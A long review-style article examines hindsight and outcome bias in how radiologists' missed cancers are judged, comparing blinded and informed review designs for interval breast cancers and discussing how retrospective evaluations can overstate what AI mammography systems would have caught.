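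Maskell, a former president of the Royal College of Radiologists, gives the example of a woman whose CT scan shows a tumour in the colon. She had an earlier scan for suspected kidney stones, with settings poorly suited to examining the colon. A radiologist who knows where the tumour is can find something like a polyp in the same place on the old scan, although no reader could have called it a polyp at the time. Maskell calls such cases "impossible errors", after the "impossible crimes" of legal theory. The standard example of an impossible crime is a traveller who smuggles chalk dust believing it is cocaine.

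Maskell thinks perhaps most of the cancers in the Mayo review were of this kind, but gives no measurement to support this. Some may have been plain mistakes, and Maskell accepts that missed abnormalities range from those that only hindsight reveals to the glaringly obvious. Schill and colleagues cite a review of cases that two or three physicians had judged normal, in which 82% had tumours visible in retrospect, up to 53 months before diagnosis. The physicians' agreement suggests that many of the tumours were hard to spot, but does not prove it, because physicians can tend to miss the same things.

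### What radiologists do when told where to look

Littlefair, Brennan and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, included normal images in an experiment modelled on a lawsuit. Twelve radiologists read 40 chest X-rays, 20 of which showed a nodule. The first reading represented the defendant's, and the radiologists knew only that the patients had been coughing for more than three weeks. Two weeks later they read the same images again, without knowing they were the same. This time the researchers told them, falsely for the 20 normal images, that another radiologist had passed every image as normal, that every patient had a lung tumour six months later, and which lobe the tumour was in.

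| Average per radiologist | Told of a cough | Told of a later tumour and its lobe |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules located, out of 20 | 7 | 9 |
| Faintest nodules located, out of 5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| False marks in the named lobe, on the 20 normal images | 4.2 | 7.8 |
| False marks outside the named lobe, on all 40 images | 18.3 | 5.7 |

With the extra information, the radiologists located two more nodules on average, and most of the gain came from the faintest ones. On normal images, they also made almost twice as many false marks in the named lobe, but their false marks elsewhere in the lungs fell by more than two-thirds. Much of the change therefore came from concentrating on one area. The share of abnormal images that they called abnormal, for any reason, did not change significantly.

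In a real informed review, the false marks would look like correct detections. Every patient in such a review developed a tumour in that lobe, so it is hard to prove that a spot a reviewer marks there was an unrelated shadow. Reviewers could then record a miss on a film taken before the tumour was visible. If an AI system had cleared that film, they would wrongly blame the system for the miss.

Every radiologist did the two readings in the same order, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the images a second time. Practice would not explain, however, why false marks increased in one lobe and fell everywhere else. Four of the 12 radiologists located no more nodules in the second reading than in the first, and three made fewer false marks in the named lobe on normal images. Health Imaging's *Hindsight is 20-20* nonetheless quotes Littlefair and colleagues, who ran the experiment,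 as saying that bias "is inevitable" when an expert knows the outcome.

Reviewers who don't know where the abnormality is may still expect to find one, because they know they are looking at failures. Littlefair and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, tested the effect of expectation on 33 radiologists. They used 47 chest X-rays, 10 of which contained a nodule, and varied the patients' histories. The radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the patients had previously had cancer than when they believed the patients were applying for visas, but they did not find significantly more nodules. Expectation seems to have lowered their threshold for calling something abnormal without improving their perception, though an experiment with only 10 nodules could easily have missed a small improvement.

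Other experiments suggest that expectation affects how radiologists search more reliably than it affects their accuracy. Littlefair, Brennan and Reed, in *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, found that radiologists searched for longer when they expected many of the images to be abnormal. In an earlier study that Diagnostic Imaging reported, Reed and colleagues told 22 radiologists to look for different numbers of abnormalities on the same chest X-rays. The radiologists' eyes moved more when they were told to look for more abnormalities, but their accuracy did not change. Together, the Sydney studies give clearer evidence that reviewers are affected by knowing where to look than by merely expecting to find something.

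### The same care with a different ending

Reviewers of an error usually have to decide whether the first doctor was at fault, as well as what was on the scan. One of the best tests of how the outcome affects that decision comes from anaesthesia. In 1985, American anaesthetists began to study closed malpractice claims to learn what had gone wrong and how much of it was due to substandard care. According to APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, the investigators decided to examine whether the reviewers were biased because the conclusions depended on the reviewers' judgement.

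Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 of these cases, in which patients had suffered either temporary or permanent injuries. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and 112 anaesthetists judged whether the care had been appropriate. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, while changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points. The outcome made a significant difference in 15 of the 21 cases.

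The anaesthetists' ratings are a poor measure of how often care is substandard, because two doctors with identical records would have received different verdicts depending on the patient's outcome. This is true even if each rating was reasonable. A case summary never contains everything, so a permanent injury might reasonably suggest that a lapse lasted longer, or was more serious, than the summary made clear. Missing information doesn't explain the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found, however, because their participants knew the exact risk. Those participants also rated the decision-maker as less competent after a bad outcome.

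A more recent European study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, asked emergency physicians and general practitioners to assess four written cases with good or bad endings. In three of the four, those who read the bad ending were more likely to call the care inadequate. They also judged the bad outcome to have been more likely. This suggests that hindsight bias may contribute to outcome bias, because a doctor who fails to prevent a likely bad outcome seems more at fault than one who fails to prevent an unlikely one.

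The exception was a patient with a headache. The physicians recognised that a bad outcome was rare in such a case, whichever ending they had read, and their ratings of the care did not differ significantly. Gupta and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern and suggested another explanation, that the outcome has less influence when the care was excellent. If they are right, reviewers are most open to bias when the care was mediocre, which is also when a verdict is most open to dispute.

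These experiments compare people who read different endings. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, instead observed doctors before and after they learned the outcome. In focus groups in England and Wales, the doctors discussed a psychiatric patient's risks and how to manage them, using a case based on a real homicide investigation. Halfway through, the researchers revealed one of three endings: the patient had died by suicide, had killed someone else, or had not been involved in any incident.

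The doctors kept their preferred plans for the patient but changed how they explained the case. Those who heard about the homicide began to emphasise parts of a letter about risk to others that they had paid less attention to before. Those who heard of no incident became far more favourable to the original management plan. The results are preliminary and come from only 10 participants, so they can't show how common such changes are. The changes resemble the shift in Fischhoff's students, who gave more weight to the facts that fitted the ending they had read.

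### Whether expertise helps

Fawver, Thomas and colleagues mention a common belief that experience protects doctors against some perceptual biases. Research on expertise and hindsight bias is divided. Schill and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about baseball's rules and terminology showed more of the bias. The researchers attributed this to a "feeling of knowing" that comes with expertise. Others have suggested that experts are more prone to the bias because their greater knowledge makes it easier to explain why an outcome had to happen.

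Other studies have found the opposite. For example, people who knew more about politics showed less hindsight bias about their predictions for the 2012 US election. Experts may remember better how uncertain a situation was, or know how often similar signs lead to nothing. Some researchers have found no relationship between expertise and hindsight bias. The results may depend on whether people made real predictions beforehand or only imagined what they would have predicted.

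There is too little evidence from medicine to settle the disagreement. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between more and less experienced radiologists, but they studied only 16 in total, so they could easily have missed a real difference. Schill and colleagues could not compare experts with novices, because people without training cannot tell a mass from a calcification on a mammogram. They also describe a study in which neuropsychologists estimated the probabilities of three diagnoses. Of those who had been told which diagnosis was correct, 58% gave it a higher probability than the group who had not been told. About half might have done so by chance, so the effect is fairly weak, but it still gives no reason to treat specialists as immune to hindsight bias.

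The effect of knowing the answer is hard to isolate, partly because expert reviewers are also better at the task. When a senior chest radiologist finds a nodule that a general radiologist missed, the reason may be hindsight or skill. A review panel of senior specialists has both advantages over the original reader, so it may be right that it would have caught the nodule but wrong to expect the same of most radiologists. To separate hindsight from skill, a study has to compare readers of similar ability with and without the answer, or the same readers under both conditions, as Littlefair and colleagues did.

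## How the design of a review changes the miss rate

Hofvind and colleagues (2005), in *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers*, asked six radiologists to reread the mammograms of 231 Norwegian women with interval cancers under several sets of rules. The share of cancers counted as missed ranged from 1.3% to 35.9%, although the radiologists and the films stayed the same.

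### Six miss rates from one set of films

For the blinded reviews, Hofvind and colleagues mixed the films under review with films from 117 women whose cancer was found at screening and 373 women without cancer. For the informed reviews, the radiologists had the later diagnostic mammograms, which showed where the tumour was.

Radiologists who worked blinded and alone picked out 46 of the 231 cancers (19.9%), which is an estimate of what another reader would have caught without hindsight. Blinded pairs picked out 54 (23.4%). Working in pairs is closer to normal Norwegian screening, in which two radiologists read every examination.

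When radiologists knew the diagnosis and worked alone, they counted 83 cancers as missed (35.9%). That figure measures what a person can find on a film after learning what is there. When the radiologists had to reach a consensus, they counted 78 (33.8%). Discussion may have persuaded a few of them to discount faint shadows, but a difference of five cancers could easily be chance.

Hofvind and colleagues also tried two rules that counted a cancer as missed only if at least four of the six radiologists scored the film as suspicious enough on a scale from 1 to 5. When a score of 2 ("probably benign") was enough, 39 cancers counted as missed (16.8%). When the score had to be at least 4 ("probably malignant"), only three did (1.3%). In the Norwegian programme, a score of 2 from either reader sends the examination to a meeting that decides whether to call the woman back, so 16.8% is roughly the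 share of cancers that most of the radiologists would have sent to that meeting.

The Royal College of Radiologists counts a discrepancy as an error only if most radiologists should have seen the finding at the time. The four-out-of-six rules come closest to testing for this. Lawyers on opposite sides of a case could accurately quote miss rates of 36% and 1% from the same paper.

The gap between the blinded and informed readings is unlikely to be due to chance. With 231 cancers, the margins of error are about 5 percentage points for the 19.9% figure and 6 for the 35.9% figure, so the two ranges do not overlap.

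Other groups have also reviewed one set of films in more than one way, mostly with fewer cancers. McCann (1999), in *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm*, summarises an experiment by Moberg and colleagues with 59 interval cancers. Ciatto and colleagues had six radiologists review the same 20 cancers three times, according to Houssami and Hunter (2017), in *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, and De Rijke and colleagues (2000), in *A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases*, mixed old films into radiologists' daily work. Harvey and colleagues (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast Carcinoma*, studied 73 patients whose cancers could not be felt and were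 found on a later mammogram. The newest comparison, by Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, covers 110 Norwegian women, most of whose cancers were found at the next screening round.

| Study | Cancers | How radiologists reread the films | Counted as missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofvind and colleagues | 231 | Blinded and mixed, alone | 19.9% |
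| | | Blinded and mixed, in pairs | 23.4% |
| | | Informed, alone | 35.9% |
| | | Informed, by consensus | 33.8% |
| | | At least four of six give a 2 or higher | 16.8% |
| | | At least four of six give a 4 or higher | 1.3% |
| Moberg and colleagues | 59 | Mixed with other films, location hidden | 12–15% |
| | | Cancer cases only, location hidden | 25–27% |
| Ciatto and colleagues | 20 | Blinded and mixed | 24% |
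| | | Told of the interval cancers, location hidden | 33% |
| | | Given the diagnostic mammograms | 42% |
| Gordon and colleagues | 21 | Embedded in daily work | 14% |
| | | Mixed, in a special session | 29% |
| De Rijke and colleagues | 92 | Embedded, both rereaders find the cancer | 15% |
| | | Embedded, at least one finds it | 36% |
| | | Informed | 25% |
| Harvey and colleagues | 73 | Blinded | 41% |
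| | | Blinded or informed | 75% |
| Moshina and colleagues | 110 | Blinded, at least two of five give a 2 or higher | 37% |
| | | Informed, by consensus | 16% |

These percentages are much more useful for comparing reviews within a study than for comparing studies, because each research group chose its own cancers and its own definition of a miss. Harvey and colleagues, for instance, counted any visible sign of cancer as a miss, even if it would not have justified a biopsy.

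These reviews differ in four ways: whether the reviewers know the outcome, whether they know the location, how many of the films are abnormal, and how suspicious reviewers must be to call something a miss. Most of the studies changed more than one of these at a time.

### Knowing that there is a cancer, and knowing where

Ciatto and colleagues came closest to adding one piece of information at a time. Their six radiologists first read 100 mammograms without knowing that 20 of them came from women with interval cancers. Two weeks later they read them again, knowing that the set included interval cancers, and two weeks after that they read them with the diagnostic mammograms, which showed where the cancers were. On average they counted 24%, then 33%, then 42% of the cancers as missed, so each piece of information added about nine percentage points. The order never varied, though, so some of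 the increase may have come from seeing the same films a second and third time.

The radiologists also agreed more after they saw the diagnostic mammograms. When they were blinded, the share of cancers they each counted as missed ranged from 10% to 40%. With the diagnostic mammograms, it ranged from 35% to 50%. The six probably agreed more partly because they had all seen the answer, so their agreement may make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

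Moberg and colleagues never told the three reviewers where the tumours were. When the films of the 59 interval cancers were mixed with 416 others, 390 of them from women with mainly normal results, the reviewers found 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers. When they saw only the interval cancers, they found 27%, 27% and 25%, almost twice as many. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the outcome from the effect of knowing the share of abnormal films, because reviewers who know that every film comes from a cancer patient know both.

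A cancer counted as a miss only if the reviewer marked the right place. In the mixed review, two of the three reviewers marked the wrong place almost as often as the right one. If Moberg and colleagues had asked only whether the woman should come back for tests, those two would have reported nearly twice as many misses without seeing any more tumours. The three reviewers would also have recalled 3%, 8% and 11% of the normal cases.

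Harvey and colleagues compared reviews done with and without knowledge of the cancer's location. Blinded reviewers saw signs of cancer on the earlier mammograms of 30 of the 73 patients. Reviewers who had the later mammogram beside them saw signs in 25 more. In most of those 25, the sign was an asymmetric density, a patch of tissue that looks denser than the same area of the other breast. Because this sign is so vague, Harvey and colleagues did not think that missing a finding visible in retrospect was always a true error.

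In the Norwegian study *True and missed interval cancer in organized mammographic screening* (Hovda et al., 2021), panels of five radiologists who could also see the diagnostic mammograms reviewed 1,010 interval cancers. They classified 24% as missed and another 28% as "minimal signs", meaning findings too slight or vague to require a recall. Asymmetries made up 65% of the minimal signs but only 36% of the misses. A review that combined the two categories would count 53% of the cancers as visible beforehand, and asymmetries would account for much of the increase.

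### How many of the films show cancer

Radiologists in a screening programme expect nearly every film to be normal. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested how much that expectation matters. Over nine months, they slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 normal, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. About 0.3% of the women screened there had cancer, and the extra films raised the share to only about 1%. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 films in a laboratory session of about three hours, in which half the films showed cancer.

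The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% in the session. Of the 15 cancers they had missed in the clinic, all six readers found the same seven in the session, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, which could be chance but would also be expected if people call films abnormal more readily when abnormal films are common.

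If these 50 films had been old misses under review by the 14 radiologists, the radiologists would have found 35 in their ordinary work and about 44 in the session. The setting and method of the review would therefore have added about nine misses to the first readers' record. The share of cancers may not explain the whole gap, since the session also differed from clinical work in other ways, such as having no effect on any patient's treatment.

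The result matters for mixed reviews because the share of films from cancer patients varies widely between them. In Moberg's experiment, about one film in six came from a woman with cancer, and in Hofvind's almost half did. Subelack and colleagues gave their three radiologists 242 interval cancers and only 90 normal films, so nearly three-quarters of the films came from cancer patients. (Their results cover only 119 of the cancers, because an AI system could not process the other mammograms.) A reader who notices that suspicious films keep turning up may read differently than they would in the clinic. Hofvind's blinded figure of 19.9% may therefore overestimate what routine readers would have caught.

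An embedded review avoids this problem by mixing old films into routine work, so the radiologists don't know it is a review. Gordon and colleagues relabelled 21 old films from interval cancer cases to look current and added them to three experienced radiologists' daily work, at most one a day. The radiologists found three of the cancers. The screening centre's normal review had classed six of the same 21 as missed. That review was a special session with about one interval cancer for every four normal films. Gordon and colleagues call it "informed" because the radiologists knew it was a review, though they did not know which women had cancer.

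The difference between three cancers and six is very small. If the two results came from separate groups of 21 cancers, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 45% of the time (Fisher's exact test), and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 38 percentage points in this direction to 11 in the opposite direction. The results came from the same cancers, which allows a more sensitive test, but even in the most favourable case, where the three cancers found in daily work were all among the six found in the special session, the p-value would be 0.25. Gordon and colleagues took the doubling as a sign of bias and thought it could support radiologists defending lawsuits. The study is better evidence that an embedded review is feasible than that it halves the miss rate. Evans and colleagues' experiment, which had 50 cancers and a clearer result, makes the same conclusion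 more believable.

Embedding is also slow. At one film a day, a screening centre would need most of a year to reread 231 cancers. It can also change how radiologists read their other films. In the Dutch study by De Rijke and colleagues, radiologists in two screening units reread 92 old cancer cases as part of their daily load. During the study and after it, they recalled more women and raised more false alarms. The increase may have had other causes, but radiologists who suspect that some of the day's films are tests have a motive to be more cautious. If they are more cautious, the embedded review no longer measures ordinary reading.

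### How much suspicion counts as a miss

Most of the comparisons in the table give a higher miss rate when the reviewers are informed. Moshina and colleagues found the opposite. The same five radiologists reviewed 110 mammograms from women later diagnosed with cancer, and 41 counted as missed in the blinded review but 18 in the informed one.

The miss rates differed mostly because the two reviews defined a miss differently. In the blinded review, a cancer counted as missed if at least two of the five radiologists gave its site a score of 2 ("probably benign") or higher. In the informed review, the panel had to agree that the findings were obvious. The informed panel also discussed only the 57 cases that at least one radiologist had flagged while blinded. It treated the other 53 as unavoidable without looking at them again, so it could not find a miss that all five had overlooked.

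The blinded pile included 90 mammograms from women who stayed free of cancer. At least two radiologists gave a score of 2 to 43 of these (48%), a higher share than among the women with cancer, so the score meant little. The comparison is a little unfair, because marks on the cancer films had to fall on the tumour, while marks on the normal films could fall anywhere. Still, a department that called back every woman who met this standard would call back about half of its healthy patients. No screening programme does that, so it is hardly an error for a radiologist not to call back a woman who met the standard.

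Stricter rules for counting a miss lower the miss rate considerably. The blinded readings yield 57 misses out of 110 (52%) if one radiologist's score of 2 is enough, but 15 (14%) if three radiologists must each give at least a 3. The second count is lower than the informed panel's.

The number of reviewers who must agree matters just as much. In Stockholm, 20 of the 59 cancers (34%) counted as missed when the reviewers saw only cancer cases and one reviewer's correct pick was enough. When reviewers from every unit had to find the cancer in both versions of the review, four (7%) did. *Incidence and interval breast cancers in retrospective assessment* (Moberg, 2003), a thesis that includes this experiment, reports a wider range, from 9% to 53%, for cancers found at the next screening round. Moberg concluded that screening programmes have better ways to check their quality than counting tumours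 that reviewers later judge were missed.

Who the reviewers worked for made little difference. Moberg found that radiologists judged their own department's films no more leniently than outsiders did, though the Stockholm reviewers knew that outsiders were also taking part, which may have discouraged leniency. Houssami and Hunter describe a similar result from Trento, Italy, where an outside panel classed 18.4% of 103 interval cancers as missed and an inside panel 17.4%.

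Reviewers can also judge whether a finding was visible separately from whether somebody should have reported it. Hoogenboom, Engels and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging*, did this with scans taken up to three years before a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer. They left out patients whose original report had clearly noted a mass. Two abdominal radiologists then read 60 CT scans from the remaining patients, mixed with 235 from people who did not develop the disease, without knowing which were which. They suspected a mass in 52% and 50% of the patients and in about 1% of the others.

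One of the two radiologists then learned everything, including the tumour's location and the other's findings. This radiologist used RADPEER, an American scoring system for peer review, to grade the 48 original CT reports that were still available, and disagreed with 27 of them (56%). The radiologist considered 14 of those misses understandable but thought the original reader should have got the other 13 right (27% of the 48 reports). Either 56% or 27% could be quoted as the review's error rate. Neither is the miss rate for pancreatic cancer in general, because the study did not include patients whose reports had clearly noted a mass.

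The scans from people without cancer make this review convincing, because reviewers who see masses everywhere would have seen them in those scans too. However, the blinding may have been imperfect. All 235 scans from people without cancer came from the radiologists' own hospital, but 40 of the 60 scans from cancer patients came from other hospitals. If those 40 scans looked different, the radiologists could have guessed which patients were ill. They also knew to examine the pancreas, whereas many of the original readers may have been looking for something else.

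The label "missed" can cover tumours that the first readers did notice. Subelack and colleagues counted 37 interval cancers as potentially missed, but in 15 of these cases the woman had further tests after the original screening, sometimes including a biopsy, that did not find cancer. Blaming the person who read the mammogram would be wrong in those cases, because any failure came later.

### What blinded readers overlook again

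Blinding looks like the fairer method so far, but blinded reviewers are radiologists doing the original task again, so they can repeat the original mistake. If a reviewer also overlooks a tumour that a careful reader should have reported, the first reader is wrongly excused. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, radiologists at their ordinary work missed 30% of a set of visible cancers. Reviewers in an embedded review with one reader per film would presumably overlook a similar share of avoidable misses, and probably a larger one, since films that somebody has already misread tend to be harder than average.

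The Dutch results allow a rough estimate of how many visible cancers a blinded reader misses. Both rereaders found 15% of the 92 cancers, and only one of them found another 21%, an average of about 25.5% per reader. Of the cancers that one reader found, the other found only about 59% (15 out of 25.5). If all the visible cancers were equally hard to see and the readers' misses were unrelated, each reader found about 59% of the visible cancers, and about 43% of the 92 were visible. Some tumours are harder to see than others, which would make the true share larger, while marks that landed on a cancer by chance would make it smaller.

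Radiologists sometimes repeat their own mistakes even when they know the patient had cancer. Godden, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Screening mammographic interval cancer review*, looked at 85 instances in which one of nine readers had passed a mammogram as normal and later helped review it as an interval cancer. In 53 of them, the reader would now have recalled the woman. In the other 32, the reader passed the mammogram as normal again, although more than one colleague at the review would have recalled her. A reader blinded to the outcome has less reason to look closely and would probably repeat the mistake more often.

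When several competent people overlook a tumour, it is reasonable to consider it hard to see and not to blame an individual for missing it. Not counting the miss as an error is less satisfactory for a profession that wants to improve, because radiologists may share a bad habit. In the pancreatic study, for example, the two reviewers saw an interrupted pancreatic duct on 20% and 42% of the CT scans taken before the diagnosis, but on none of the 235 scans from people without the disease. If radiologists in general pay too little attention to the duct, a panel of blinded radiologists who read as they always do would also overlook an interruption and report that nothing was wrong.

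Hofvind and colleagues recommend that a review include both blinded and informed readings, for the sake of learning. The Dutch study included both, and its percentages allow a rough estimate of how the verdicts overlapped. The informed reviewers classed about 23 of the cancers as screening errors. Blinded readers had recalled about 17 of those at least once, and these are the firmest cases of error because the blinded and informed readings agree. Both blinded readers had passed the other six or so. Those verdicts may reflect hindsight bias, or three or more people may have made the same mistake in turn, and a department would have to look at each film to decide. Blinded readers also found about 16 cancers that the informed reviewers did not class as errors, so knowing the answer evidently does not make reviewers class every cancer that another reader could have seen as an error.

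Under the English screening programme's guidance *Breast screening*, updated in 2024, at least two reviewers independently read the old mammogram without seeing the diagnostic one and write down any abnormality and how suspicious it looks. They open the diagnostic mammogram only afterwards, to check whether they marked the right place. This order stops them from revising their first impression to match the tumour. They still know that every woman whose mammogram they read has had cancer, because the guidance does not ask for normal mammograms to be mixed in. By contrast, *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a review from August 2025 in which Norwegian radiologists had the diagnostic images and the tumour's location for every case from the start.

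In England, the reading of a mammogram counts as "unsatisfactory" only if the cancer is obvious and all the reviewers would have recalled the woman. If anyone disagrees, or if the reviewers feel that the cancer is obvious only with hindsight, the case goes into a milder category, "satisfactory with learning points". Only an unsatisfactory reading triggers the legal duty of candour. A unit could reduce its number of unsatisfactory readings by adding reviewers, because each extra reviewer might disagree.

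According to the guidance, most readers would have detected about 7% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram. Another 13% showed changes too subtle for most readers, and the remaining 80% were not visible. The guidance uses the term "false negatives" only for the 7%, while *Interval cancers explained in the NHS breast screening programme*, a set of notes for patients and professionals, uses it for all 20%, about 1,200 cancers. The notes add that, according to a national survey, screening units classify these cases differently, so even two English units that follow the same guidance may not have comparable miss rates.

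## Judging AI and radiologists on the same old images

Researchers who test an AI system on scans from before a diagnosis often know who developed cancer when they choose which scans to use, how high a score counts as a warning, and whether a mark is close enough to the tumour to count as a catch. These choices can introduce hindsight bias even though the system isn't given the later diagnosis.

### Marks made four years before the diagnosis

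Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, ran two AI models on about 130,000 screening examinations from a Norwegian hospital. Model A was a commercial product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, and model B came from a Norwegian research institute. Each model gives an examination a risk score and marks the areas of the image that raised the score.

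Norway invites women to screening every two years. Radiologists had found cancer at screening in 281 women for whom the hospital also had mammograms from two and four years earlier. Martiniussen and colleagues kept only the 61 women whose two earlier mammograms had both scored in the top 10% on at least one model. Model A scored 43 women this high and model B 47, with 29 in both groups. Two radiologists who knew where each cancer was then looked at each woman's three mammograms and agreed on what had been visible at that spot.

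| | Four years before | Two years before | At diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A marked the cancer site | 26 of 43 | 35 of 43 | 42 of 43 |
| Radiologists called the marked site negative or non-specific | 23 of 26 | 31 of 35 | – |
| Model B marked the cancer site | 27 of 47 | 35 of 47 | 44 of 47 |
| Radiologists called the marked site negative or non-specific | 24 of 27 | 29 of 35 | – |

On examinations from four years before the diagnosis, model A marked the site of the later cancer in 61% of cases and model B in 57%. The radiologists called 89% of these correctly marked examinations negative or non-specific, which means they saw either nothing or something that they thought was unlikely to lead to a recall. For each model, only three marked sites showed more than non-specific signs, and only one of the three was obvious.

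Hindsight is unlikely to explain the 89%, because knowing where the tumour grew should have made the radiologists more inclined to see it. Leniency might explain some of it, since both radiologists worked for the hospital whose readings they were judging, and Martiniussen and colleagues acknowledge this.

The models may pick up patterns that radiologists cannot see, as Martiniussen and colleagues suggest. Model A marked the site in both standard views of the breast for 18 of the 43 women, which would be hard to do by luck. But a model can mark a harmless feature near the place where a cancer later grows, or one that raises the risk of cancer without being cancer. On images from four years before diagnosis, the radiologists saw a feature at only 17 of the 61 sites, and at 12 of those they saw only calcifications, which are common in healthy breasts.

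The figures of 61% and 57% cover only women who later had cancer and whose scores had been high twice, so they also do not mean that AI can find most cancers four years early. Model A gave two high scores and marked the right place four years ahead for 26 of all 281 women, or 9%. In three of the 281, about 1%, the radiologists also saw more than a non-specific finding. The model may have marked a few more cancers, because the 9% leaves out any that scored high only once.

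In the other 17 of model A's 43 cases, the marks from four years earlier did not match the cancer site. A study based only on scores would have credited the model with those cancers too.

### Women without cancer who score just as high

A top-10% threshold flags one examination in ten, but fewer than one in a hundred of all examinations show a cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues estimate that about 93% of flagged examinations are not cancer, which would be about 12,000 of 12,900 for each model in their data. A direct count from elsewhere in Norway, using a different AI system, gives nearly the same result. In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, 10,406 of 99,489 examinations got the highest score, and 704 of those involved a cancer found at screening or in the interval after it. The other 9,702 were about a tenth of all examinations without cancer.

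The most useful comparison for the 61 women would be with women who also scored in the top 10% twice in a row but stayed healthy. Model A gave two high scores to 15% of the women who later had cancer. About 1% of healthy women would get two in a row if high scores were random each time, and about 10% would if the same women always got them. The true share is probably in between, so the model does seem to give more high scores to women who will develop cancer, but the study cannot show how many false warnings came with each correct one.

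*Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Subclinical Breast Cancer Detection* (Gjesvik, Moshina and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of running the same commercial model on three consecutive mammograms from each of 116,495 women, whether or not they developed cancer. Of these women, 1,607 had a cancer found at the third screening or within two years after it. With the threshold set at the top 1% of scores, the model flagged 73 of the 1,607 (4.5%) on the first mammogram, four to six years before the diagnosis. It also flagged 849 of the 114,888 women who did not develop cancer (0.7%).

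Flagged women were therefore about six times as likely to develop cancer as unflagged women. A flag could help a screening programme decide whom to examine more often. However, 92% of flagged women did not develop cancer during the study, so a flag is a poor reason to say that a radiologist should have recalled a particular woman.

Some of the AI score may reflect a woman's general risk rather than a tumour already present. On the first mammogram, the breast that later developed a screen-detected cancer scored 19.2 on average, and the same woman's other breast scored 9.5. Breasts of women who stayed free of cancer scored 7.1. The women with cancer were about two years older on average, which may account for part of the difference between 9.5 and 7.1.

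A companion study by Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, examined 120 mammograms that both models had scored in the top 5%. They came from women whom both radiologists had passed as normal and who still had no cancer after two more screening rounds. About 70% of the AI marks on these images were on calcifications alone. Calcifications alone were also the most common visible feature at the cancer sites four years before diagnosis, so a mark on them is weak evidence that a model has detected a cancer. In cancers already large enough for screening to find, the calcifications usually have a different shape, which helps radiologists tell them apart.

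### What counts as a catch

The credit that AI gets for interval cancers depends heavily on what counts as a catch. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, started from 305 Norwegian interval cancers, of which 122 had received Transpara's highest score of 10 on the earlier mammogram. Four radiologists reviewed 120 of the 122 with the AI marks and the diagnostic images in view. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* reports a similar review of 46 interval cancers after screening with tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in thin slices. The table applies four definitions of a catch to each set of cancers, from the loosest to the strictest.

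| What counts as a catch | 305 cancers, ordinary mammograms | 46 cancers, tomosynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| A high AI score (10 for ordinary mammograms, 8–10 for tomosynthesis) | 122 (40%) | 27 (59%) |
| A high score and a mark on the cancer site | 93 (30%) | 16 (35%) |
| The same, and radiologists see at least a subtle finding that might justify a recall | 25 (8%) | 10 (22%) |
| The same, and the finding is obvious | 13 (4%) | 5 (11%) |

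Under the second definition, AI gets credit for marks that nobody could have acted on without knowing the outcome. Koch and colleagues calculate that catching 30% of interval cancers would require recalling every woman with a score of 10, or two to four times as many recalls as the programme makes now. The third definition is more realistic, but it relies on radiologists who already know about the cancer to say what was visible, so even 8% may be too high.

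The threshold matters as much as the definition. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an earlier version of Transpara on the last screening mammograms of 429 Swedish women with interval cancers. The system gave 143 of them a score of 10. It marked the right place in 83 of the cases where two radiologists saw at least minimal signs. If radiologists had acted on all 83, there would have been 19.3% fewer interval cancers. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field, the reduction falls to 11.2% with a threshold that recalls 4% of women and to 4.7% with one that recalls 1%. These figures, like Hofvind's miss rates, come from applying different rules to the same set of images.

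A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing which women had cancer can pick one that makes the AI look good. Setting the threshold beforehand, based on how many extra cases the radiologists can handle, prevents this. The Swiss programme that Subelack and colleagues studied has since made AI a third reader. The programme set the threshold at 55 so that no more than 15% of all cases would go to a consensus meeting.

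News coverage can make it sound as if AI caught cancers that it only marked in retrospect. In The ASCO Post's *AI Enhances Detection of Missed Breast Cancers on Screening Tomosynthesis*, the radiologist Manisha Bahl says that an algorithm can "retrospectively detect and correctly localize" nearly a third of interval cancers. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wrote in the headline of its account of the study that AI catches one third of them, although no woman in the study was diagnosed any earlier.

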